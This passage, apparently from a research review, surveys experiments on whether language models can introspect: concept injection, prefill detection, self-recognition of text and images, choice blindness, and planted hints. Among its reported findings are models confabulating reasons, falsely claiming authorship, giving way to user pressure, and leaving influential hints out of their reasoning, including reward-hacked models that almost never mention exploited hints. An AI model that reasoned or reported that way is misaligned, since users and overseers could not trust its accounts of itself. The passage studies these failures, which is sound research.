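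To measure the effect of steering alone, the researchers made the same injection but asked the model only for the main object and the first word that came to mind. The 34.7% comes from a lenient scoring method that sometimes accepts associations, such as "loyalty" for a dog. Under exact-word scoring, the rate was 31.3% when the researchers asked about thoughts and 3.3% under steering alone. The table uses exact-word scores for both.

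| Model | Reported an injection (%) | Identified the concept (%) | Named it under steering alone (%) | Reported it as visible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7 | 31.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0 | 6.0 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0 | 5.3 | not comparable | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7 | 0.7 | 21.3 | 1.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

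Only Gemma named the concept more often when the prompt asked about thoughts. LLaVA did not follow the instructions for the steering test, so it can't be compared. Qwen3-VL-8B fits Lederman and Mahowald's description well, since it reported most injections but could rarely identify the concepts. Gemma doesn't fit it, and steering alone can't explain its answers. However, Gemma is also one of the models that could not distinguish an injection from a strange prompt, so naming a concept does not show that it can identify where the concept came from.

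Gemma's success depended heavily on the image. When the image showed an unrelated object, identification by the lenient method fell from 34.7% to 2.7%, and reports of any injection fell from 44.7% to 15.3%. Photographs had the same effect. When the injection was at an earlier layer, an object did not suppress the reports. Gemma sometimes correctly named both the object it saw and the injected thought, such as a laptop and an airplane, but only for about 9% of the concepts. In LLaVA, a visible object instead raised identification from 6.7% to 16.0%.

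Stronger injections did not make it easier for Gemma to report the injected concept as a thought. When shown a grey image, Gemma never claimed to see the concept at an injection strength of α = 0.1, but did so in 22.7% of trials at 0.2 and 51% at 0.4. The wording of the prompt mattered just as much. Removing the statement that thoughts are separate from the image reduced identification to 10.0% and raised claims of seeing the concept to 65%. Asking about the injection before asking about the image reduced identification to zero.

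In that last case, Gemma still had the information. The researchers found a direction in its activations, at a later layer, that separated trials where it leaned towards reporting an injection from trials where it leaned against. Adding this direction raised identification from zero to 38.7%, with one false alarm on 12 neutral images. Under another prompt, based on Lindsey's, the same change produced many more claims of an injection but almost no correct identifications, and Gemma still reported the concept as visible in about half of the trials. A missing report can therefore mean that the model had the information but did not use it, or that it mistook the concept for part of the image.

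Images could also cause false reports of injected thoughts. Under a reworded prompt, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of the pictures of objects, although none had been injected. When shown an apple, it named "temptation" as the thought. This resembles the gaslight result, with a picture in place of the strange prompt.

The researchers also computed concept vectors from pictures and added them at the positions in the language model that hold the image. Gemma then reported the concept as visible in up to 62% of trials and almost never as injected. When they added random vectors there instead, Gemma reported an injection in up to 46% of trials. Gemma could thus detect that something was wrong with its image input when the change was meaningless, but usually reported a meaningful change as something visible.

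In the final experiment, Gemma wrote one-sentence captions for 108 ordinary photographs, using a prompt that didn't mention thoughts. Without an injection, no caption mentioned the chosen object, which was absent from the photograph. When the object's visual vector was injected, 87% of captions mentioned it. When asked directly whether the object was in the photograph, Gemma said yes 12–19% of the time with an injection and 7% without, and unrelated or random vectors had similar effects. Testing only with yes/no questions would therefore miss most of the false reports that appear in captions.

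Ben-Levi and colleagues suggested that some mirages come from a false image in a model's activations. The captions show that such a state is enough to produce a false description, even with a real photograph in the context. But the researchers created the state in this experiment, so mirages may normally arise in some other way.

### Separate generators and unified models

A separate image generator's activations never enter the assistant model, whether or not the system returns the picture to it. Better introspection would not help the assistant explain why the noise led to a red scarf, because the relevant activations are in the generator.

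The language model could in principle report its own part of the work, such as having represented a blue scarf while writing a prompt that named no colour. The activations at the words of that prompt can still influence its reply when the user asks later, because the model either processes the earlier text again or reuses stored results from the first time. If "blue" appeared only in hidden reasoning that the product later deleted, the states that went with it would be lost too.

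Seeing the picture could make such a report less likely. When the injected concept matched the object in the image, Gemma nearly always reported seeing the object, but at its best layer it also reported the concept as a thought only about 1% of the time. An assistant that had planned a red scarf and then saw one might mention only what it saw. If it had planned a blue scarf but saw a red one, Gemma's other results suggest it might not mention blue, or might claim to see it. This is an extrapolation from one model and artificial states.

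A unified multimodal model computes at least some of the drawing states itself, with the amount depending on its design. If the same network predicts both text and image tokens, the states that led to a red scarf can remain available to it when it later writes the reply. *SelfThinker* (2026) describes Bagel as sending the tokens for reading and drawing through separate specialised parts. Reading and drawing therefore share less in Bagel. If a model draws by diffusion, the states from the intermediate steps could help only if the system kept them after finishing the picture.

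Even in a fully shared network, a model that got the scarf's colour from the image tokens would only be reading its own output. An introspective report would have to describe something the picture does not show, such as that the model had nearly made the scarf blue.

The concept-injection experiments described here do not test whether models know what is in the images they generate, because they asked for verbal reports from models that were not generating images. Most experiments with unified models do not test this either. In *UniCorn*'s UniCycle test, a model answers questions about its own picture while it can see the picture. In Zhang's *A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems* (2026), a model describes an image, draws a new one from the description and reasons about the result. Even strong models often struggled, but they too could see the picture.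 *Reversing the Flow* (2026) comes closer to testing self-knowledge, though it tested a unified model's judgement of what would be useful, not its reports of an internal state. The model chose which edited picture would help it answer a question. It could write sensible editing instructions but could not reliably tell which edits would help.

A direct test could inject the pattern for "green" into a unified model while it draws the dog, at a strength too weak to change the picture. The tester would then ask the model whether it had represented any other colour for the scarf. The tester would have to store the altered activations, because recomputing them from the finished picture would erase the change. A second copy of the model, with the same conversation and picture but no injection, would show how often the model guesses "green". Asking the altered copy for the first colour that comes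 to mind would measure how much the injection steers it towards saying "green". Repeatedly mentioning green in the prompt, with no injection, would test whether the model can tell its own drawing states from a suggestion in the text.

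## Experiments on whether models recognise their own outputs

When the user uploads the picture of the dog in a new conversation and asks, "Did you make this?", the assistant model no longer has the tool call as evidence. Position in the conversation is another cue, since text in the assistant's turn normally comes from the model. Here that cue would be misleading, because the picture is in the user's message, where pictures usually come from someone else. The style might reveal the picture's origin if the model has learned what its product's pictures tend to look like. A watermark or a record attached to the file might also reveal the origin, if something in the system can read it.

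Outsiders could use all of those cues too, but two others come from the model's own workings. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the words it wrote are mostly ones it gives a high probability. It may also still have activations from just before an output, which can show what it was about to produce. Both cues are more useful for text than for pictures. An assistant model that calls a separate generator never assigns probabilities to the pixels, and the old activations are gone in a new conversation.

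### Recognising text

Most experiments on self-recognition use text, and their results conflict. As Lindsey recounts, Panickssery and colleagues found that models could to some extent distinguish their own text from text written by people or other models. Davidson and colleagues, using different prompts, found that models simply picked the answer they considered best.

*Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they had written a text and, in a separate task, which model had written it. Only four ever named themselves as the author, and accuracy was rarely above chance. The models named the GPT and Claude families too often, apparently because they associated those names with high-quality writing. A GPT model with this bias would often identify its own text correctly without recognising it.

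Researchers can also test self-recognition with a prefill, which is text that someone else places in the assistant's turn so that it looks like the model's own output. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model preferred indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven phrasings. They then inserted text that argued for one of the options, placing it in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer or as a complete earlier reply. Afterwards, they asked the model whether any of its text had come from someone else.

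Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9–35% of the prefills that argued against its usual choice, depending on where they were. It never disowned text that nobody had tampered with. The researchers combine the two kinds of accuracy into one score:

Balanced accuracy = ½ × (Pr("me" | own text) + Pr("not me" | inserted text))

A model that always claims the text as its own scores 50%. Opus 4.5 scored 55–68% because it correctly identified all of its own text but failed to detect many prefills.

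Opus 4.5 seems to have detected prefills mainly by their style. When the prefills imitated five of its own replies, its detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for inserted reasoning and from 35% to zero for inserted answers. It detected 93% of prefills rewritten in pirate dialect, but DeepSeek V3 detected none of these.

A model can also reject the content of a prefill without detecting that someone else wrote it. On a set of ethical and safety-related questions, Opus 4.5 abandoned the position in the inserted reasoning 87% of the time, but its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertion was only 53%. In one case, the inserted reply was that it was wrong to wake a niece for school. Opus 4.5 reversed this verdict and attributed it to "overthinking", as if it had written the reply itself.

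### Longer transcripts and differently worded questions

The same researchers also used longer transcripts, in which the inserted text did not argue for anything. Six models produced transcripts of three kinds: coding tasks with many tool calls, other AI agent tasks, and everyday chats about subjects such as gardening. Each model then judged whether it had written the assistant's side. When testing Claude models, the researchers left out transcripts by other Claude models because their style might be nearly identical.

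The researchers worded the question in four ways. The basic version asked whether the model had generated the messages or someone had inserted them. Another left out insertion and asked whether the model had written every word. A third mentioned a possible prefill attack and invited the model to reason before answering. The most detailed version explained how such attacks work and listed signs to look for, but asked for an immediate answer. The table shows the lowest and highest balanced accuracy across the four wordings.

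| Model | Coding tasks (%) | Other agent tasks (%) | Everyday chats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.2–80.0 | 49.8–73.2 | 50.5–55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7–86.3 | 45.7–74.9 | 49.3–58.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.0–81.3 | 49.4–66.9 | 41.7–54.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0–58.2 | 49.9–77.7 | 53.5–74.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.0–52.0 | 49.7–52.3 | 44.2–60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.2–56.9 | 47.1–52.6 | 49.5–51.2 |

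When the question did not mention insertion, nearly all the scores were close to 50%, though Sonnet 4.5 scored 77% on the coding tasks. Opus 4.6 scored 54% on the coding tasks with the basic wording and 86% with the detailed one. The Claude models did best on coding tasks and were close to chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 did better on chats than on coding. If the models had a general sense of what they had written, their scores should not depend so much on the task and the wording.

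Some of the cues had little to do with authorship. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim coding work as their own when it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful solution by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." The testing software had also attached hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 correctly disowned one message because it noticed them. Removing the tags changed Opus 4.5's attribution rate on chats by 24 percentage points.

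To compare models on the same material, Wang and colleagues also took 198 existing conversations and, in some copies, replaced one assistant reply with a reply from another source. They asked 14 models how likely it was that the reply had been replaced. The best, Opus 4.6, would rate a replaced reply as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. But the tested models had not written the original replies either, so the test measures whether they can spot a change of author. When asked only to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement.

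### A signal in the model's predictions

A model's predictions may distinguish its own text from other text even when its answers don't. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this with entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next word:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum covers every possible next word, and p is the probability the model gives each word. If the model gives two words a 50% chance each, H is 0.69. If it gives one 90% and the other 10%, H is 0.33.

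One experiment gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers to the same 20 prompts from itself and four other models. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers. Llama might simply write unusually predictable text, so the experiment also tested every pairing of the five models. Each was less uncertain when reading its own text than when reading any of the others'. This difference was absent in the version of Llama without chat training and essentially absent in the smallest models, which had about two billion weights.

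The signal may come from how surprising each word is. The surprise of a word is S = −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that word before reading it. G. and Lindsey added single words of varying surprise to a fixed text and found that the change in entropy roughly followed

ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

with a positive a. A word more surprising than expected therefore tends to raise the model's uncertainty about what follows. In an ordinary chat format, β was strongly negative, so uncertainty fell even after a word that was exactly as surprising as expected. The researchers then found activation patterns that tracked surprise and pushed the model's activations towards them. Pushing towards high surprise raised the entropy and pushing towards low surprise lowered it, so these patterns are at least part of the cause. On this account, the model may be responding to predictable text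 whoever wrote it, and its own text is usually the most predictable.

The same study tested whether Llama could report that its answer had been prefilled. One prompt asked it to think of a food and explain why it found the food interesting. When the researchers started the answer with "Haggis is", Llama usually reported a prefill. They then replaced the stored results of processing the user's message with those from a message asking for a description of haggis. Across five topics, this kind of replacement reduced the probability that Llama would report a prefill from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth. The reverse replacement could make Llama report a prefill in an answer it had written freely, and did so at some point in the reply for all eight topics tested.

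The replacement worked even when it was made after the answer was complete, just before Llama gave its verdict, so Llama seems to determine whether the answer was its own only when asked. The part of the change that involved surprise and entropy had no effect on the verdict, while the rest reproduced the whole effect. Llama's lower uncertainty on its own text and its verdict therefore have different causes.

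G. and Lindsey interpret the verdict as a comparison between the answer and a topic the model had already chosen. But the replaced results also contained the user's request. An answer about haggis fits a request for haggis, so Llama might have compared the answer with the question rather than with any plan of its own. The test also used one older model and simple prompts.

### Accepting a word after the fact

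Lindsey's earlier experiment avoids this problem because it leaves the request unchanged. Claude read a sentence and was asked for the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey prefilled its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". On the next turn, he asked whether Claude had meant to say that or if it was an accident. Claude usually apologised and called it an accident.

Lindsey then used concept injection to add the pattern for "bread" to Claude's activations while it read the sentence, before the prefilled word. He tested 50 pairs of sentences and words, and Claude Opus 4.1 called the prefilled word an accident much less often when he injected the matching concept at the most effective layers, slightly past the middle of the network. As a control, he injected an unrelated concept to check that the effect depended on a match with the word. Injecting the matching concept after the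 word, during the question about it, did not have the same effect. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect of the Claude models, though many others showed some.

Opus 4.1's answer therefore depended partly on its state before the word appeared. If it had only reread the sentence and judged whether "bread" was a likely reply, the injection should have made no difference. But the injection made the answer wrong. Opus 4.1 had not chosen the word, and the intention it claimed had come from Lindsey. It also invented reasons why the word had come to mind. When a model accepts an output as its own, then, this may show only that the output matches an earlier state, and the match can exist without the model having produced the output. ("Experiments that check the reasons a model gives" covers related tests, in which researchers give a model false feedback about its choice.)

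If pictures work the same way, an assistant model whose activations represented a blue scarf while it wrote the prompt might accept someone else's picture of a blue scarf as its own and reject the picture of a red scarf that its prompt produced. None of the experiments above tested this.

### Recognising the source of a picture

Generated pictures often carry enough information to identify their generator. In *Could AI Trace and Explain the Origins of AI-Generated Images and Text?*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected real photographs and pictures that five generators had made from the photographs' captions. They trained ordinary image classifiers to name the source of each picture. The best classifier scored 0.97 overall and 0.98 for pictures from DALL·E 3, where 1 means no missed or false identifications. It did so well partly because some generators had an obvious style, such as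 DALL·E's cartoon look.

*GPT-ImgEval* (2025) looked for traces that are harder to see. Most existing detectors identified GPT-4o's pictures as AI-generated with over 95% accuracy, and one that looks for traces of enlargement reached 99%. GPT-4o also returned a sharp picture when asked to reproduce a blurry one unchanged, so its pictures may go through a sharpening or enlarging step that leaves traces. These detectors are separate programs, and a chat assistant doesn't gain their abilities just because its company made the generator.

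Fang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to explain why pictures were attributed to particular generators. Its explanations for OpenAI's models were consistent but less specific than those for other companies' models. The researchers compare this to the difficulty of evaluating oneself. However, GPT-4o and DALL·E 3 are different models, and explaining an attribution is a different task from recognising a picture.

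Assistant models can be good at a related task, telling AI portraits from photographs. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 198 portraits to 19 models. A third were real photographs, and the rest were versions of the same people made by ChatGPT and by Google's Imagen 3. Each model first saw four labelled examples. GPT-5.6 Sol had a balanced accuracy of 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 AI portraits, but also called 22.7% of the photographs AI-generated.

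The models' answers depended heavily on their bias towards or against saying "AI". Claude Opus 4.8 identified 96.2% of the AI portraits, but only because it answered "AI" for 87% of all the images. It was right about 31.8% of the photographs. Llama 4 Maverick had the opposite bias and identified 9.1% of ChatGPT's portraits. About a quarter of the images also received a different answer at least once over six runs, five of which used new labelled examples, though some of this was ordinary variation between runs.

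None of this tests whether a model can tell its own pictures from those of other generators. To test this directly, researchers could give the same prompts to several generators, remove metadata and visible marks from the files, and upload each picture to the assistant in a new conversation. They would ask whether the assistant's own product had made the picture, and score the answers by balanced accuracy. They should also ask a model from another company whether the assistant's product had made each picture. If that model did equally well, the assistant would have recognised a familiar style, without privileged access to the picture's origin.

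### The screenshot mirror test

The post *ChatGPT can learn indirect control* describes an informal test of self-recognition in images. In a Twitter thread, a user sent several multimodal models screenshots of the ongoing conversation and asked them to describe the images. Most soon worked out what the images were. The user called this passing the mirror test, which tests whether an animal recognises itself in a mirror.

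The post then describes a game based on this, in which ChatGPT was told that an unstated rule determined the image in each message, and that it had to make the images contain the names of the seven days of the week. The rule was that each image was a screenshot of the current window, so ChatGPT only had to write the names in its reply. It first assumed that the image was fixed and suggested editing it. After the second image it asked for a hint, and after the third it worked out the rule. It succeeded in three of four attempts at the game.

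A screenshot of a chat is mostly text that is already in the model's context. A model that can read images can notice the match, as could any person with the transcript and the screenshot. The window may also show the product's name. To control the next image through its replies, ChatGPT also had to work out that its replies affected the images, but it reasoned this from visible evidence. Researchers could test how much the text contributed by blurring the words or replacing them with a different conversation in the same window. Asking about the dog differs from both the thread and the game because the dog picture contains no words from the conversation.

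### Chatbots asked about fakes from their own company

People ask chatbots whether pictures are real, and journalists have checked the answers. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) tested three chatbots for NewsGuard, which tracks false claims online. The journalists made 20 videos promoting false claims with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and used a free tool to make a copy of each without Sora's visible watermark. They uploaded both versions to each chatbot and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", so each chatbot was asked 40 questions about the watermarked videos and 40 about the copies. An answer counted as a failure if the chatbot called the video real, denied that it was AI-generated or declined to answer.

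| Chatbot | Failures without the visible watermark | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 38 of 40 (95%) | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 31 of 40 (78%) | 0% |

ChatGPT was almost always wrong about videos from OpenAI's own generator when the logo had been removed. When the logo was present, the chatbots usually cited it as evidence. In one case, Grok misread it and attributed the footage to "Sora News", which does not exist. When Chomnalez and Marchl asked OpenAI about the results, its spokesperson said that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated. ChatGPT disclosed this in only 2.5% of the tests.

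The audit included no real videos, so a chatbot that called everything AI-generated would have had a perfect score. Opus 4.8's results on portraits show why this omission matters. The audit's failure rates show that the chatbots often gave false assurances, but they don't measure how well the chatbots distinguished real videos from fake ones. Sora is also a different model from the one that writes ChatGPT's replies. The audit dates from January 2026, and the portrait results suggest that newer models may do better, at least with still images and labelled examples.

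AFP found cases involving still pictures. *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025) describes a fabricated photograph that appeared to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal. People asked Google's AI Mode, a chatbot in its search engine, whether the picture was real, and it said yes. AFP traced the picture to a web developer who had made it with Nano Banana, Google's own image generator. Gemini also called a picture of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir genuine, although AFP's analysis found that Gemini had made it. Fact-checkers notice such cases because the answers are wrong, so the cases don't show how often chatbots answer correctly.

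Chatbots also have trouble verifying real photographs. *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos*, by Eugenio and colleagues in Columbia Journalism Review, describes a test at Columbia University's Tow Center. The center gave seven chatbots ten photographs by news photographers and asked them to confirm that each was real and identify details such as where and when it was taken. The article reports that all seven failed to identify the photographs' origins correctly.

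### Watermarks and attached records

In one part of NewsGuard's audit, Gemini did correctly identify five out of five pictures from Google's own Nano Banana Pro as AI-generated, after the testers had removed the visible watermark. The sample is small, but an invisible watermark called SynthID probably explains the result. Google also puts this watermark in its pictures, and the Gemini app has a tool that checks for it.

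An invisible watermark is a pattern of pixel changes too slight for people to notice but that a matching detector can find. Google says it designed its SynthID watermark to survive changes such as cropping. Heavy editing can still weaken a watermark, as can redrawing the picture with another generator. OpenAI also uses invisible watermarks in pictures made with its tools, along with C2PA metadata. C2PA is an industry standard for attaching a signed record to a file, and the record can name the tool that made the file. Software can use the signature to detect changes to the record, but the signature doesn't prevent the record from being removed. A screenshot lacks the original record because it copies only what is on the screen. Some websites also discard metadata when they process uploads.

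A vision encoder receives pixels, so it can't read a record stored elsewhere in the file. An invisible watermark is in the pixels, but a model is unlikely to detect it without being trained to. In both cases, a separate program has to check for the record or watermark and give the assistant model the result as text. If the user uploads the dog picture and the program reports a SynthID watermark, the assistant can correctly reply that Google's AI made the picture. It would give the same reply about a picture from another user's conversation, and so could any other chatbot with access to the program.

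A negative result is less informative. The Gemini tool covers only content made with Google's AI, so it was no help with Sora's videos. A picture without a detectable watermark might be a photograph, the output of another company's generator, or one of Google's own pictures after enough editing. An assistant therefore can't conclude from a negative result that it did not make the picture.

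## Experiments that check the reasons a model gives

A tool call in the conversation can show that the assistant's product made the picture of the dog, but not the reason for the red scarf. Reasons are harder to check than descriptions because researchers can't compare them with the picture. To tell whether a stated reason is right, researchers have to know what caused the output, so they usually introduce the cause themselves. Psychologists used this method with people decades before researchers applied it to language models.

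### Stockings, detergent and a swinging cord

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a consumer survey in which they asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

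In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named the first example they could think of in various categories. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide as a detergent. On average, the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students said they named Tide because it was the best-known detergent, or because their mothers used it. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all could still recall them.

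When asked about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them. To check this, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by their estimate of how many had been influenced. The result ranged from 0 to 244% across the eight target words, so for some words many more students reported an influence than were estimated to have experienced one.

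Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions by judging which causes seem plausible, not by observing their own thinking. In one test, they gave 152 students an excerpt from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, either with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the excerpt, but 86% of those who had read it said it had made the excerpt more moving. Students who had read the version without it predicted almost exactly the same effect. The readers' reports about themselves were therefore no better than an outsider's guess. Song and colleagues use the same comparison to test language models for privileged access.

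Even a correct reason can be a guess of this kind. In 1931, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach both at once, and asked people to tie them together. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier casually put a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Slightly under a third of them mentioned his hint, and only after persistent questioning. Some people had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. They all credited that hint and denied that the moving cord had helped at all. Nisbett and Wilson therefore doubt that the people who named the right hint had observed its effect.

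The same applies to an assistant model. If the user asks for a red scarf and the assistant later says the scarf is red because the user asked for red, that explanation is probably correct. But the assistant could have reached it by the same kind of reasoning that produced "to match the sea".

Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations where they expected people to be wrong about their reasons, so these experiments don't show how often such mistakes happen in everyday life. Their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. The interpretation of the stockings survey is also disputed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is meant to be about. For instance, a shopper might know that she preferred one pair without knowing that its position had made her prefer it.

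### When one half of the brain explains the other

Split-brain patients are a closer parallel to an assistant with a separate image generator. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat severe epilepsy. In a test from the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to one patient's left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. He picked a chicken from a set of pictures with his right hand and a shovel with his left, which the right hemisphere controls. His left hemisphere had not seen the snow, and when they asked him why he chose those pictures, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

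An assistant model is in a similar position when it explains a picture that another program drew. But the patient's choice of a shovel had a reason: one half of his brain had seen snow. The red scarf came from random noise and the generator's learned tendencies, so no part of the system has a reason for it. The patient could also see which picture he had picked, while the assistant model may not have seen the scarf. However, the assistant model usually has the prompt it sent to the generator, whereas the patient's speaking hemisphere had no record of what the other hemisphere had seen.

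### Reasons for someone else's choice

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two women's faces they found more attractive, then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why. In three of 15 trials, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, a card trick left people holding the face they had rejected instead. They failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, an effect known as choice blindness. Some gave reasons that fitted only the face in their hand, so these could not have been their reasons for choosing the other one.

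*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that earlier comparisons found no significant difference in certainty, specificity or emotion between the reasons people gave for their real choices and those they gave for swapped ones.

However, people may notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, asked 41 people to choose between colour photographs on a screen and swapped eight of each person's choices. The participants objected to 56% of the swaps. When the researchers later revealed the swaps and asked which pictures had been swapped, the participants correctly identified more than 80% of the ones they had let pass. Their pupils had also widened more for swapped pictures than for unswapped ones, even when they said nothing. Ten people never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part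 of the experiment.

A second experiment, with black-and-white photographs of faces, gave weaker evidence that people noticed swaps without mentioning them. In it, 23 people later identified only about 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned. People probably missed some swaps, though they may also have forgotten some by the end. Someone can therefore give a fluent reason for a choice they never made either because they didn't notice the swap or because they were willing to go along with the question, and it may not be possible to tell which from a transcript.

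### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Someone who asks an assistant model "Why did you make the scarf blue?" assumes that the model chose the color, but it may not have. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) studied such false attributions in people and in language models. The task was to decide which of two replies to a user is better, which is also a task that helps train chat assistants.

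Wu first tested 50 people, each of whom made 20 comparisons. In four of these, the page that asked for their reasons presented the rejected reply as their choice. They failed to report 91% of the swaps. One participant had picked a reply about why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. As in the work of Grassi and colleagues, some people had noticed more than they reported at the time. Nine who had reported no swaps during the task described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards.

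Wu then gave 200 pairs of replies to fifteen language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model chose a reply and explained its choice. In the choice-blindness condition, Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other reply and asked it to elaborate. In the pressure condition, Wu described the choice correctly but called the other reply much better and suggested that the model reconsider. The control condition used the same calm wording as the choice-blindness condition but named the reply the model had chosen.

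Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1–33.0%. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 called reply A unhelpful and vague, then accepted Wu's false claim that it had preferred A and praised A for being focused and clear.

Social pressure had a much larger effect. Among the thirteen models that Wu tested correctly in this condition, the median model gave way 91.4% of the time. (Because of a coding error, the other two received the false attribution and the pressure together.) A model that knows what it chose may still abandon the choice as soon as a user disagrees. So if a user sounds pleased that the scarf is blue and asks why, an assistant model could give a reason for blue even with the red scarf in its context.

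The models had an advantage over the people because they could reread their first answers in the conversation. To find out how much this mattered, Wu repeated the experiment with the reasons removed from the first answer, leaving only "A" or "B". A model could still catch a false attribution by checking it against the letter. Four models now accepted false attributions significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model accepted them less often, and six caught nearly all of them in both versions.

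Wu takes this to mean that some models compare the question with the text of their earlier reasons, while others go back to the two replies, so both groups are using a transcript. The experiment never removed the choice, so it doesn't show what a model does when it has no record. It also left out the leading models of 2026, which may be better at checking.

An assistant model without the picture has less information to check a claim against than the models in this experiment did. It can see from the prompt that nobody specified blue, so it could answer that it never chose a colour. But nothing in its context contradicts the claim that the scarf is blue. Wu also found that models accepted false attributions more readily when their first preference had been weak, and the assistant model had no recorded preference for the scarf.

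### Reasons for a choice that did not exist

The models in Wu's experiment had each made a choice, but Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, asked models to give reasons for choices they had not made. Shkolnikov gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". After a few other questions, Shkolnikov asked which option the model had chosen.

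No particular choice can have existed before that last question. A language model's activations depend on its weights and the text so far, and until then the text was the same in every run. Shkolnikov had written the word "DONE" into the conversation instead of letting the models produce it. Randomness comes only from drawing words from the probabilities that the model assigns, and the system had not yet drawn any. The runs therefore could not contain different hidden choices, such as 3 in one and 7 in another. Yet when the models were asked, their answers were spread across all ten options.

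The models could keep a secret choice when one existed. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, they later gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. In another version, Shkolnikov let the random draw pick an option and left that answer in the conversation. When he asked again, the models favoured the same option in about 99% of cases.

The models' explanations followed the same pattern. When Shkolnikov asked the models to complete a sentence that began "I chose index N because", they justified whichever option was now in the conversation. When the prompt had supplied both a choice and a reason, such as that 8 is an even number, the models gave that reason.

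Shkolnikov publishes no figures for the explanations, so it is unclear how consistent this was, but the main argument depends little on the exact rate. If a random draw picked option 7, no earlier reason can explain why this run produced 7 and another produced 3. A reason might still explain a general tendency, such as favouring 7 over 1 in every run. And a model that writes hidden notes before it answers could record a choice there before anyone asks about it.

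"Blue, to match the sea" could come about in the same way. The assistant model gives several colours some probability, the system samples "blue", and the rest of the reply has to fit a blue scarf. If the system had sampled "yellow", the sentence might have continued "to match the sand". To test this, someone could put different colours into the assistant's unfinished reply and let the model complete it. If the model gave an equally good reason for every colour, none of those reasons could explain why it had named blue.

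### Planted hints

Both experiments show that models can give reasons for choices they did not make. A different kind of test asks whether they mention a cause that did affect them. Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question. The tester asks again, adding that a professor thinks the answer is B, and the model switches to B. If it then argues for B entirely from the subject matter, its reasoning has left out something that made a difference. Testers summarise this as

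Acknowledgement rate = (changed answers where the model admits the hint's influence) / (all answers that the hint changed)

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they biased prompts with cues such as worked examples whose answers appeared in a pattern of positions, or an answer attributed to an authority. The biases changed the models' answers, but the step-by-step reasoning did not mention them.

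Companies now train many models to write out long reasoning before they answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two such models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length and detail don't show that reasoning is honest. In the same study, models that had been rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

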